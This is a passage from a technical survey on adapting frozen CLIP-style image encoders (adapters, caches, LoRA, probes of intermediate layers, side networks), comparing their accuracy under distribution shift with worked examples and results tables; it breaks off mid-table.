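A(f) = ReLU(f·W₁)·W₂

f* = α·A(f) + (1 − α)·f

W₁ reduces the image vector to a quarter of its dimensions, and W₂ restores the original number. The residual path, (1 − α)·f, carries the original features past the adapter, and the residual ratio α sets how much the adapter contributes. CLIP then compares f* with the usual class vectors, so at α = 0 the model is zero-shot CLIP.

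On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 60.5% at α = 0 to 61.3% at α = 0.2, then fell to 59.1% at α = 1, which removes the residual path. On textures, where zero-shot CLIP is weak, the best value was 0.6, which raised accuracy from 40.7% to 66.1%. The residual path therefore protects the original features only if α suits the task. Gao and colleagues tried several values for each dataset and reported the best result, which makes the method look better than it would with a value fixed in advance. Someone with no labelled images from the new domain can't choose α this way, and a value that works well on photographs may be too high for sketches.

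### A cache of labelled examples

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tip-Adapter*, dispensed with training altogether. Their method stores the image vector and label of every training example, then compares each new image with all of them. The score for a class is

score = α·Σᵢ exp(−β(1 − f·fᵢ)) + f·w

where the sum covers the stored examples of that class, fᵢ is the vector of example i, and w is the class's text vector. The second term is the zero-shot score. In the first, an identical stored image adds 1 and a less similar one adds less, with β controlling how fast the contribution falls. On ImageNet, α = 1 and β = 5.5 worked best.

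This example uses the lemon and banana class vectors from the first worked example, (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), and a cache with one photo of each fruit. The lemon photo has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the banana photo has (0, 0.6, 0.8). A new sketch of a lemon has the vector (0.28, 0.96, 0). Its similarity to the lemon photo is 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.936, so that photo adds exp(−5.5 × (1 − 0.936)) ≈ 0.70 to the lemon score. Its similarity to the banana photo is 0.576, which adds 0.10 to the banana score. The second row of the table is a sketch of a banana with the vector (0, 1, 0). Each cell gives the lemon score followed by the banana score.

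| Image | Zero-shot | Cache | Total at α = 1 | Total at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch of a lemon | 0.80, 0.77 | 0.70, 0.10 | 1.50, 0.87 | 1.15, 0.82 |
| Sketch of a banana | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.33, 0.11 | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.77, 0.86 |

The cache widens the lemon sketch's narrow margin in favor of the correct label. But the banana sketch is closer to the lemon photo than to the banana photo, so at α = 1 the cache changes a correct zero-shot label to a wrong one. At α = 0.5 both sketches get the right label. A cache of photographs can therefore overfit its source domain without any training. This risk is limited for images unlike anything in the cache, because the cache barely changes their scores. At a similarity of 0.3, a stored photo adds only 0.02, so the label depends on the zero-shot scores.

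Tip-Adapter-F trains the stored image vectors and keeps their labels fixed. The next table shows accuracy with CLIP's ResNet-50 and 16 images per class.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | ImageNet Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 60.3 | 53.3 | 35.4 |
| Linear probe | 56.1 | 45.6 | 19.1 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 63.6 | 55.7 | 35.7 |
| Tip-Adapter | 62.0 | 54.6 | 35.9 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 65.5 | 57.1 | 36.0 |

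Most of the gain on ImageNet carries over to ImageNet-V2, but almost none carries over to sketches. Training the cache took five minutes on one graphics card, compared with 50 minutes for CLIP-Adapter and almost 15 hours for CoOp, which has to run the text encoder at every step.

Tip-Adapter-F trains 16 times as many values as the linear probe, yet it loses no accuracy on sketches while the probe loses 16 points, so a small parameter count can't be what prevents the loss. Tip-Adapter-F probably holds up because it always adds the zero-shot scores, whereas this probe learned its classifier from scratch. Adding those scores doesn't prevent a loss if the cache has too much weight. In the untrained version, raising α to 4 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 59.1%, below zero-shot CLIP.

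### Low-rank updates inside the encoder

LoRA, which came from work on language models, replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + B·A

For a d × d matrix W, B is d × r and A is r × d, where the rank r is much smaller than d. Training changes only A and B. With d = 768 and r = 8, they hold 12,288 values, about 2% of the 589,824 in W.

The low rank limits how many directions a layer's output can move in, but not which images the update affects. Suppose W leaves its input unchanged, A = (1, 0), and B is the column (0, 0.5). The update then adds half of an input's first entry to its second. A photo with features (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 1.1), and a sketch with features (0.28, 0.96) becomes (0.28, 1.1). An update learned from the photo therefore also moves the sketch, by almost half as much. Removing B·A restores the original encoder exactly, but while it is in use, such changes can reduce zero-shot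 accuracy on other tasks, as they did in Xia's experiments.

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues measured the effect under distribution shift with ViT-B/16. Their comparison also includes a random mask, which trains a fixed, randomly chosen tenth of the weights, and two LoRA variants designed for robustness. PACE adds noise to the adapted features and penalises inconsistent outputs, and SoMA trains only the less important components of each weight matrix.

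| Method | ImageNet (%) | Four variants (%) | DomainNet, other domains (%) | iWildCam, familiar cameras (macro F1) | iWildCam, new cameras (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.2 | 59.1 | 70.1 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Linear probe | 77.0 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 31.6 | 24.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.7 | 56.5 | 61.5 | 46.5 | 36.4 |
| LoRA | 83.7 | 59.9 | 69.0 | 49.7 | 35.9 |
| Random mask | 83.2 | 60.5 | 69.4 | 47.9 | 35.2 |
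| PACE | not reported | not reported | 71.5 | 43.1 | 32.3 |
| SoMA | not reported | not reported | 71.2 | 50.8 | 36.2 |

LoRA matched full fine-tuning on ImageNet and avoided most of the loss that full fine-tuning caused on DomainNet. Its average accuracy on the ImageNet variants was slightly above zero-shot CLIP's, even though accuracy fell from 76.4% to 69.3% on ImageNet-R and from 51.6% to 46.6% on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-V2, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.0%.

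Limiting the update with either LoRA or a random mask helped under changes of style. The random mask did about as well as LoRA, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on low rank. The linear probe again lost accuracy because of its new head, and on DomainNet it lost more than LoRA did.

### The methods side by side

Wang and colleagues ran many of these methods on the same encoder, ViT-B/16, with 16 images per ImageNet class. Their comparison leaves out LoRA but includes visual prompts, trained vectors that the image encoder processes along with the picture. Like LoRA, visual prompts change the image features without changing the stored weights. CuPL uses class descriptions written by a language model and no training images.

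| Method | ImageNet (%) | Four variants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, one prompt | 66.75 | 57.15 |
| CuPL | 69.64 | 60.04 |
| CoOp | 71.69 | 59.24 |
| CoCoOp | 71.02 | 59.91 |
| Visual prompts, first layer only | 72.75 | 60.80 |
| Visual prompts, every layer | 72.78 | 59.12 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 71.61 | 58.03 |
| Tip-Adapter | 70.26 | 60.16 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 73.64 | 59.63 |
| Linear probe | 73.74 | 60.29 |
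| Linear probe averaged with the text-based head | 71.97 | 60.73 |
| Full fine-tuning, image encoder | 72.81 | 61.29 |
| *Finetune like you pretrain*, both encoders | 74.33 | 58.24 |

Every method beats the single prompt under distribution shift. CuPL also beats it by almost three points, without using any images, and does better than CoOp, CoCoOp, CLIP-Adapter and Tip-Adapter-F. Better text improves robustness here as much as most of the training methods do.

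More training on the source domain often made a method less robust. Training the Tip-Adapter cache raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ImageNet variants by half a point. Putting visual prompts in every layer instead of only the first did not improve ImageNet accuracy and lowered accuracy under shift by 1.7 points.

The linear probe does far better than in the early papers. In Zhou and colleagues' 2021 experiments, a probe on the same encoder averaged 46.3% on these four variants. Wang and colleagues recommend initializing the probe from the class names, and this initialization probably explains most of the 14-point difference. Many of the early claims that prompts and adapters are more robust than a linear probe were therefore based on comparisons with a weak probe.

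Full fine-tuning has the best accuracy under shift in the table, ahead of every method that freezes the encoder. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for the encoder, and the earlier few-shot experiments showed that small steps remove much of the danger of fine-tuning. With few images and a mild shift, freezing is not clearly more accurate than careful fine-tuning or training only the top blocks.

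### Averaging several adapters

Few-shot users rarely have enough labelled images to tune an adapter. Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, trains several CLIP-Adapters with randomly chosen settings and averages their outputs:

a(f) = (1/K)·Σⱼ Aⱼ(f)

Each adapter starts from different random weights, so averaging the weights would not work. Instead, Roschkowski stacks the adapters' hidden layers side by side to form one wider adapter, whose output is exactly the average of the individual adapters' outputs. The wider adapter still needs a residual ratio, r, to mix its output with the original features.

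The table shows ViT-B/16 with four images per ImageNet class, six adapters and r = 0.6.

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Single adapter, average (%) | Soup of six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.5 | 69.9 | 70.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.3 | 47.8 | 48.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.0 | 48.3 | 49.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.7 | 75.9 | 76.9 |

The soup beat the single adapters everywhere but stayed below zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. As with model soups, averaging can't remove mistakes that all six adapters learned from the same kind of photographs, but lowering r can, because it restores more of the original features.

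The soup is also less sensitive to a poor choice of r. With two images per class on 11 datasets, using r = 0.9 instead of the best value lowered average accuracy from 69.4% to 65.9% for single adapters and from 70.2% to 68.2% for the soup.

### Adapters that merge into the weights

R-Adapter, the method of Kim and colleagues, puts adapters inside both encoders, after the attention and feed-forward parts of every transformer layer. Each adapter adds a linear correction to its input X:

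h(X) = X + X·W_adp

Because the adapter has no nonlinear step, it can merge with the layer before it. If that layer has weights W_org, the merged weights are

W_rep = W_org·(I + W_adp)

where I is the identity matrix, and the layer's bias changes in the same way. The finished model has the original size and speed. Multiplying the adapter by α before merging gives

W_org·(I + α·W_adp) = (1 − α)·W_org + α·W_rep

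which is weight averaging for that layer. If W_org is the single number 2 and W_adp is 0.1, the fully adapted weight is 2.2, and α = 0.5 gives 2.1, halfway between the two. Users therefore get WiSE-FT without storing a second full model. The same trick works for LoRA, since W + α·B·A lies between W and W + B·A.

Kim and colleagues also switched off each adapter at random 20% of the time during training, so that the network would still work when relying on its pretrained layers. They then used a moving average of the adapters' weights. The full version trains 20.5 million parameters, about 13% of the two encoders' size. The table gives results for ViT-B/16 trained on all of ImageNet.

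| Method | Trained values (millions) | ImageNet (%) | Five variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0 | 68.3 | 58.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.7 | 80.7 | 52.8 |
| WiSE-FT | 86.7 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| *Finetune like you pretrain*, with weight averaging | 149.6 | 82.9 | 63.1 |
| R-Adapter | 20.5 | 82.0 | 64.8 |

R-Adapter beat zero-shot CLIP on all five variants, including ImageNet-R (79.1% against 77.6%) and ImageNet-A (57.5% against 50.1%). In Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' experiments, LoRA lost accuracy on those last two.

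In experiments with the smaller ViT-B/32, two existing kinds of adapter inside the encoder averaged 48.5% and 48.3% on the variants, better than full fine-tuning (44.2%) but slightly below zero-shot CLIP (48.7%). Scaling the adapters by α = 0.5 contributed most to R-Adapter's robustness. Adding only this scaling to the basic version raised the average by 5.8 points to 53.5%. The complete method reached 54.3%, compared with 53.3% without random switching and 54.0% without the moving average.

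The number of trained parameters mattered much less. With 16 images per class, a rank-1 version of R-Adapter with only 60,000 parameters scored 71.7% on ImageNet and averaged 61.6% on four variants. The full version, with over 300 times as many, scored 73.9% and 62.4%, so a small parameter count does not appear to be the main protection for robustness. Kim and colleagues list a zero-shot average of 58.4% in this comparison, but that figure covers five variants. The zero-shot average on the four variants is 59.5%, so R-Adapter improves on zero-shot CLIP by two to three points.

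### Training a random tenth of the weights

GMixout, from Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, limits how much of the encoder changes at once but eventually trains all of it. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a random tenth of the weights and freeze the rest.
2. Train the chosen weights for k steps, for example 100.
3. Average the result with the weights from before those k steps, Φ ← λ·Φ + (1 − λ)·Δ, where Φ holds the earlier weights, Δ the newly trained ones and λ is 0.5.
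4. Choose a new random tenth and continue from the average.

The averaging halves each round's change to a weight. Unlike Mixout, it doesn't pull the weight back to its pretrained value, so the weight can still move far over many rounds.

In Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' DomainNet tests, GMixout averaged 72.6% accuracy, against 70.1% for zero-shot CLIP and 69.0% for LoRA. It beat zero-shot CLIP whichever domain it was trained on, while few methods in the comparison beat it even on average. With ViT-L/14@336, training GMixout on sketches raised accuracy on the other domains from 79.2% to 81.4%, whereas LoRA lowered it to 75.7%.

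Averaging alone doesn't explain the gain. When the team kept the same averaging schedule but trained all the weights at once on DomainNet sketches, accuracy on the other domains was 68.3%, compared with 75.3% for GMixout. They argue that the random selections act like an ensemble, because different parts of the network learn in different rounds and make different mistakes. Keeping each selection for 200 or 300 steps instead of 100 raised accuracy to 76.2%.

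With ViT-B/16, GMixout used less memory than full fine-tuning (2.6 GB compared with 3.2 GB), but each step took longer (123 milliseconds compared with 70). LoRA used 2.3 GB and took 78 milliseconds per step.

The method's advantage was smaller on ImageNet. It averaged 60.7% on the four ImageNet variants, against 60.5% for the random mask, and scored below zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On iWildCam it had the best macro F1 in the comparison, 51.8 on familiar cameras and 38.4 on new ones, though setting λ too high lowered both scores.

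## Where frozen features fall short

Linear probes, text prompts and adapters placed after the encoder can use only what the frozen encoder outputs. If the encoder has discarded the information that separates two classes, none of these methods can recover it.

### Two classes with the same features

In this invented example, an image has three properties: whether it shows something oval, whether it shows wheels, and how yellow it is. The encoder's earlier layer keeps all three but weakens the colour, and its last layer drops the colour.

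| Image | Input (oval, wheels, yellow) | Earlier layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Lime | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| School bus | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

The last layer separates fruit from buses perfectly but gives lemons and limes the same vector. In general, if g(x₁) = g(x₂) for an encoder g, then h(g(x₁)) = h(g(x₂)) for every function h, however many parameters h has. If half of the fruit photos show lemons and half show limes, no classifier trained on the last layer can average more than 50% accuracy on them, even with more labelled photos. Full fine-tuning and LoRA avoid this limit because they change g.

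Real encoders rarely give two images exactly the same vector, but CLIP gives some clearly different images nearly the same one. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched ImageNet and part of LAION for pairs of images that look clearly different but have a CLIP cosine similarity above 0.95 (an angle of less than about 18 degrees). The same pairs had a similarity below 0.6 (more than 53 degrees) under DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. A classifier can magnify a small difference between CLIP vectors, but it also magnifies irrelevant variation of the same size, and it needs more labelled examples to find the direction that separates the images.

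### Missing or only unread

Low accuracy doesn't prove that information is missing. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an idealised CLIP must give the same vector to a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere and to one with the colours swapped. The real CLIP does seem to confuse such pictures. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) had it choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, for computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. It was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

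Linear classifiers trained on the frozen image vectors predicted the colour of a particular object, such as the cube, from eight possible colours with 96% accuracy on combinations of colour and object absent from training. The idealised proof therefore does not apply to the released encoder, whose image vectors contain information about which colour belongs to which object. The text vectors are poorly aligned with that information, however. Applying a linear transformation to the text vectors improved the matching without changing either encoder.

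In other cases, the information is in a part of the encoder's output that CLIP doesn't use. CLIP's vision transformer produces one vector for each patch of the image and one summary vector, but CLIP compares only the summary vector with text. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which passes all 576 patch vectors from the same frozen encoder to a language model. The test used pairs of photos that differ only in whether one object is to the left or right of another, and a model had to match both photos correctly. CLIP did this for 1.9% of pairs and LLaVA-1.5 for 93.2%, while guessing would give 25%. A version of LLaVA trained with only the summary vector scored 8.7%, compared with 68.9% for a version trained the same way with the patch vectors.

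As *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out, a failed linear probe shows only that the information is not linearly decodable. The summary vector might still contain it in a form that a different decoder could recover.

In ordinary classification, the gains from adding a second encoder hint at what CLIP's output lacks. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers on 16 images per class and averaged their accuracy over 11 datasets. Classifiers using frozen CLIP features averaged 80.6%, and adding features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, raised this to 87.1%. Adding SigLIP instead, which was trained on captions as CLIP was, gave 85.5%, barely above the 85.0% of SigLIP alone. DINOv3 seems to supply visual detail that caption-trained encoders either lack or represent in a way that is hard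 to learn from a few examples, though part of the gain may come from DINOv3 being a stronger encoder.

### Reading earlier layers

Each layer of a network computes its output from the previous layer's output, so later layers can lose information about the image but can't add any. In the fruit example, the earlier layer still encodes the colour that the last layer loses. A linear classifier on that earlier layer can separate lemons from limes by checking whether the third number is above 0.25, without any change to the encoder. The very first layers are usually a poor choice, because they hold the information in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

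Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained a linear classifier on each layer of frozen networks using only in-distribution data, then picked the best layer with a few labelled out-of-distribution images. On Waterbirds, where most training photos show water birds against water and land birds against land, worst-group accuracy rose from 79.4% with the last layer to 87.1% with the best one. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, it rose from 56.0% to 82.0%.

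To explain the gains, they compared the average squared distance between training and test images of the same group, such as blond men, with the average among the training images alone. A layer's sensitivity is

sens = |1 − dist(training, test) / dist(training, training)|

If the two averages are 3 and 2, the sensitivity is 0.5. For minority groups, sensitivity was much higher in the last feature layer than in the middle of the network. The last layer had moved test images from these groups away from the training images, so a classifier fitted to the training images performed poorly on them.

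These large gains came from ResNets that had trained on the same datasets, so their last layers could have specialised to them. Transformers gained less: with plenty of OOD images for training the classifiers, using the best intermediate layer changed their accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.3 points on three datasets. Across the networks tested on ImageNet variants, the average gain was 0.9 points on ImageNet-A and 0.3 on ImageNet-R.

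Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran a much larger test, with 15 vision transformers and 18 datasets. They probed seven points inside every layer as well as its output. They did not test CLIP, but they tested AIMv2, which also learns from captions. The table gives results for the 307-million-parameter versions. Each classifier was trained on the dataset it was tested on. The gain is for the best point anywhere in the network.

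| Dataset | AIMv2, last layer (%) | Gain at best point | DINOv3, last layer (%) | Gain at best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 99.6 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| DomainNet sketches | 79.4 | 1.0 | 77.4 | 1.4 |
| iWildCam | 71.6 | 1.9 | 67.1 | 5.8 |
| DomainNet infographics | 56.4 | 3.4 | 49.9 | 2.7 |
| DomainNet quick drawings | 60.7 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 7.0 |

Gains rose with a dataset's average error (Spearman correlation 0.87), which Odonnat and colleagues use to measure how hard the dataset is to transfer to. But accuracy has more room to rise on hard datasets. For a transformer trained on class labels, using the best point removed more than half of the errors on flowers and only 7% of those on quick drawings. The corruption experiment is better evidence that earlier layers help under shift. The team trained classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on blurred or noisy ones. As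 the corruption worsened, the gain increased and the best point moved towards the input.

The gains in the table are upper bounds, because the team used test accuracy to choose the best point to read from. Always reading the last layer just after the nonlinear step of its feedforward network, where the vector is wider than the layer's output, recovered 42% of the possible gain on average. Choosing the best layer but reading only its ordinary output recovered 32%. Some of the information obscured in the last layer's output is therefore still available inside that layer.

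The closest evidence for CLIP comes from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang et al., 2025), which studies a large encoder trained with CLIP's contrastive loss. Some of its intermediate layers matched or came close to DINOv2 on object detection and depth estimation, and to AIMv2 on questions about images. On most of these tasks, accuracy then fell steeply towards the output. In a ViT-L/14, roughly the last six layers seemed mainly to build the single vector that CLIP compares with text. The decline was smaller on tasks closer to pretraining, so using CLIP's earlier layers should help less with classifying everyday objects than with locating them.

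### Radar images of human movement

Some tasks use images so unlike photographs that frozen features do badly even when the classifier trains on target-domain images. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-Supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift* (Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues, 2026) tested this with radar recordings of activities such as walking, sitting down and falling. A spectrogram turns each recording into an image of how fast parts of the body move towards or away from the radar over time. The main encoder was the small version of DINOv3, which had trained on natural images without labels or text.

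The team adapted the encoder on source data, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to ten labelled examples per class from the target domain. For the frozen baseline, they skipped the first step. The test people were never among those who supplied the ten examples. There were three shifts:

- Cross-age: from people aged 21–44 to people aged 45–98, with the same radar.
- Cross-orientation: from people moving towards or away from the radar to people moving across its view, which compresses the range of speeds it records.
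- Cross-dataset: from one collection to another, with a different radar, room, processing method and group of people.

The parameter-efficient method was PiSSA, a form of LoRA, and it trained 3% of the model's parameters. PiSSA initializes the trainable low-rank matrices from the strongest directions of each weight matrix and freezes the rest.

| Encoder and adaptation | Cross-age (%) | Cross-orientation (%) | Cross-dataset (%) |
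|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, frozen | 64.7 | 38.2 | 63.9 |
| DINOv3, full fine-tuning | 82.1 | 81.4 | 30.9 |
| DINOv3, PiSSA | 77.5 | 83.6 | 66.9 |
| ImageNet transformer, frozen | 66.3 | 29.3 | 55.3 |
| ImageNet transformer, LoRA | 77.2 | 75.8 | 57.3 |

On the cross-orientation shift, both frozen encoders did badly, while adapting DINOv3 on the other directions of movement more than doubled its accuracy. The frozen features still contained some of the relevant information, since a classifier trained on four-fifths of the people in the same collection, with all directions included, reached 73.3% over ten activities. Ten examples per class were probably too few for a classifier to isolate that information in features built for photographs. Besides learning about radar, the adapted encoders also benefited from source data that came from the same pool of people as the test data.

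On the cross-dataset shift, full fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 63.9% to 30.9%, barely above the 29.4% from always guessing the most common activity. PiSSA gained 3 points over the frozen encoder. It performed best on the two harder shifts, but full fine-tuning performed best on the mildest one, cross-age.

The learning rate may account for much of full fine-tuning's collapse. Chelouche and colleagues used AdamW with a peak rate of 10⁻⁴ for 60 epochs with every method. In Mrabah and colleagues' few-shot experiments with Adam, a constant rate of 10⁻⁴ ruined CLIP's performance, while 10⁻⁶ worked well. The radar models kept about 94% accuracy on new people from the source collection, so in-distribution validation would not have revealed the problem. A lower rate might have narrowed the gap between full fine-tuning and PiSSA.

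The results for frozen features bear more directly on CLIP, since CLIP also trained mainly on web images and probably saw few radar spectrograms. The exact figures may not carry over. DINOv3 has no text encoder, so the study had no zero-shot classifier to preserve. CLIP's features also differ from DINOv3's, and the choice of encoder mattered a lot in this study. On the cross-dataset shift, switching from the ImageNet transformer to DINOv3 added 8.5 points on average, while switching from LoRA on the attention layers to PiSSA on all layers added 1.1.

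### Frozen encoders inside multimodal language models

Many multimodal language models use a CLIP-type encoder to turn an image into patch vectors, which the language model processes along with the text. Developers must decide whether to keep training the encoder. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on the same data with the same total compute, including any encoder pretraining. The pretrained encoder was a MetaCLIP model, which uses CLIP's loss, and the language model had 1.7 billion parameters. The table gives average scores in percent.

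| Vision encoder | All visual questions | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, frozen | 45.5 | 56.5 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 48.8 | 55.1 |
| MetaCLIP, updated | 47.5 | 59.4 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| Trained from scratch | 49.0 | 60.3 | 41.4 | 43.4 | 51.1 | 54.3 |

Updating the encoder helped most with reading text and charts, where small marks change the answer, and hardly helped with questions that depend on knowledge. Freezing it improved scores on language-only tasks by less than half a point.

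In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues updated a MetaCLIP encoder at a tenth of the usual learning rate. The average score over all visual questions barely changed, but the score on text and charts fell from 36.6% to 32.9%, and the score on vision-centric questions rose from 46.0% to 48.4%. Reading text seems to need larger changes to the encoder, while some other visual abilities benefit from staying closer to the pretrained features.

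Other comparisons found smaller or mixed effects. In *Circle-RoPE* (2025), unfreezing the encoder of a 3-billion-parameter model for 800 steps raised accuracy on science diagrams from 75.8% to 77.5% and on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, from 42.7% to 43.9%. It lowered both scores on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, by 0.6 and 1.1 points. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) found little difference between frozen and trainable encoders late in the training of two Qwen models. Those encoders had already been trained together with a language model, so they probably had less to learn.

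Unfreezing the encoder matters more when the model has a new kind of task. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports that training the vision encoder, though it was already strong, greatly improved a model that produces vectors for search across text and images. For robot control, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, found that freezing the vision encoder lowered the success rate in one simulator by 21 to 42 percentage points. Training the encoder on control-related data first, then freezing it for the final training, improved results, so the problem was at least partly what the encoder had learned before it was frozen.

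### Data, detail and distance from web images

The amount of data determines how much an unfrozen encoder can learn. On the smaller radar collection, with about 2,100 spectrograms, full fine-tuning beat frozen DINOv3 features on new people from the same collection by 8 points (94.0% against 86.4%). On the larger one, with about 17,700, the gap was 25 points (97.9% against 73.3%). The tasks also differ, so data alone may not explain the wider gap. At the largest data scale, Brown and colleagues' encoder trained from scratch did at least as well as the pretrained one, so with enough data, pretraining may give no advantage for freezing to preserve.

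Unfreezing the encoder is more likely to help when a task depends on fine detail that the pretraining captions rarely mentioned. A caption such as "quarterly sales chart" does little to train an encoder to represent the height of each bar. A high score on object recognition doesn't show that the encoder kept such detail. As Brown and colleagues pretrained MetaCLIP for longer, its ImageNet accuracy under a linear probe rose from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the finished model's average score on visual questions fell from 43.2% to 41.6%.

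The further a domain is from web images, the less useful frozen features are, and the riskier it is to unfreeze the encoder when the training set is small or unrepresentative. Radar has both problems, which may be why training a small low-rank update worked best there on the harder shifts. Unfreezing part of the network is another compromise. *IRIS* (2026) fine-tuned six vision encoders, starting from different depths, and found that unfreezing only the deepest layers left too little capacity for the task, while unfreezing too many layers destroyed useful low-level structure.

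A useful check before unfreezing any of the encoder is to fit linear classifiers to several layers, and to both the patch and summary vectors, using increasing numbers of labelled images. If an earlier layer does well, the encoder can stay frozen. If accuracy keeps rising with more labels, the information is probably present but hard to find. If every classifier levels off far below a network trained on the images themselves, the frozen features are probably missing something the task needs.

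## Side networks that run beside a frozen encoder

A side network is a smaller, trained network that receives the same image as the frozen encoder, and the method combines their outputs. The side network can add information that the frozen encoder's output lacks, such as the colour that distinguishes a lemon from a lime.

Designs differ in what the side network reads and in whether its output goes back into the encoder.

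### Combining two outputs

Zhang, Sax and colleagues (2019), in *Side-Tuning*, combine the two networks only at the end:

R(x) = α·B(x) + (1 − α)·S(x)

Here B(x) is the frozen network's output, S(x) is the side network's output, and α is a learned weight. At α = 1, only the frozen features remain, which is the opposite of the convention in WiSE-FT.

The method's main purpose was to learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. Each task gets its own side network, and the frozen network never changes. But the user must know which task an image belongs to in order to pick the right side network.

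One experiment took a network trained to estimate surface curvature and adapted it to classify objects. With four million training images, a classifier on the frozen features reached 45.4%, full fine-tuning 62.8% and side-tuning 63.3%. The frozen features evidently lacked much of what the task needed, and the side network could learn it from the images. But this side network was a full copy of the original, and a network trained from scratch did almost as well (62.3%). With 100 images, side-tuning (24.8%) was not meaningfully better than the frozen features (24.4%).

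The team also tested small side networks on 12 vision tasks. Using the side and frozen networks together gave an average rank of 1.36 (lower is better), compared with 2.10 for the side network alone and 2.55 for the frozen network alone, so both contributed.

### Reading the encoder's intermediate layers

Sung, Cho and Bansal (2022), in *LST* (short for Ladder Side-Tuning), found that combining the outputs only at the end worked poorly for transformers on language tasks. Their side network also reads the output of the encoder's intermediate layers, through connections like the rungs of a ladder. Layer i of the side network receives

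μᵢ·hᵢ + (1 − μᵢ)·sᵢ₋₁

where hᵢ is the output of the matching encoder layer, sᵢ₋₁ is the output of the previous side layer, and μᵢ is a trained number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. A linear layer first shrinks hᵢ to the side network's width. In most of the experiments this was an eighth of the encoder's width, so a vector of 768 entries became one of 96. The side network's last layer then makes the prediction.

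DTL (Disentangled Transfer Learning), which Fu, Zhu and Wu (2023) introduced in *DTL*, has a much smaller side network and feeds its output back into the encoder. At each block i, it adds a low-rank function of the block's input zᵢ to a running total:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + zᵢ·wᵢ

For a 12-block vision transformer, each matrix wᵢ has rank 2. From the seventh block onwards, DTL adds this total to the block's output after passing it through an activation function θ that sets most negative values close to zero:

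z′ᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ₊₁ + θ(hᵢ₊₁)

DTL keeps every pretrained weight, but the next block processes the adjusted features. This changes the encoder's output, as LoRA does, so the features can drift. The table compares these designs with CPNet, a side network built for CLIP.

| Design | What the side network reads | Where its output goes | Encoder's own features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-Tuning | the image | added to the encoder's final output | unchanged |
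| Ladder Side-Tuning | the input embeddings and intermediate layers | the classifier | unchanged |
| DTL | the input to every block | back into the later blocks | changed from the seventh block |
| CPNet | the embedded image patches | added to the encoder's final output | unchanged |

### Memory saved during training

Training works backwards from the loss to each weight. For a layer that computes aᵢ₊₁ = σ(Wᵢaᵢ + bᵢ), Sung and colleagues write the gradients as

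∂L/∂Wᵢ = (∂L/∂aᵢ₊₁)·σ′ᵢ·aᵢ

∂L/∂aᵢ₊₁ = (∂L/∂aᵢ₊₂)·σ′ᵢ₊₁·Wᵢ₊₁

During training, the graphics card must store the input aᵢ for every layer whose weights it updates, and the slope of the activation function, σ′ᵢ, for every layer that the gradient crosses. LoRA avoids storing most of the inputs but still has to store the slopes. Inputs and slopes take up about the same amount of memory, so LoRA can save at most about half of the total. When the side network sends nothing back into the encoder, training needs these values only for the side network, where they take up about an eighth of the memory if its layers are an eighth as wide.

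The table shows peak training memory in two separate experiments. Sung and colleagues adapted T5, a language model, to language tasks. Fu and colleagues adapted a ViT-B/16 with no text encoder to 19 image datasets with 1,000 training images each.

| Method | T5, memory (GB) | T5, average score | ViT-B/16, memory (GB) | ViT-B/16, average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 17.6 | 85.2 | 4.7 | 68.9 |
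| LoRA | 12.6 | 85.3 | 3.0 | 74.5 |
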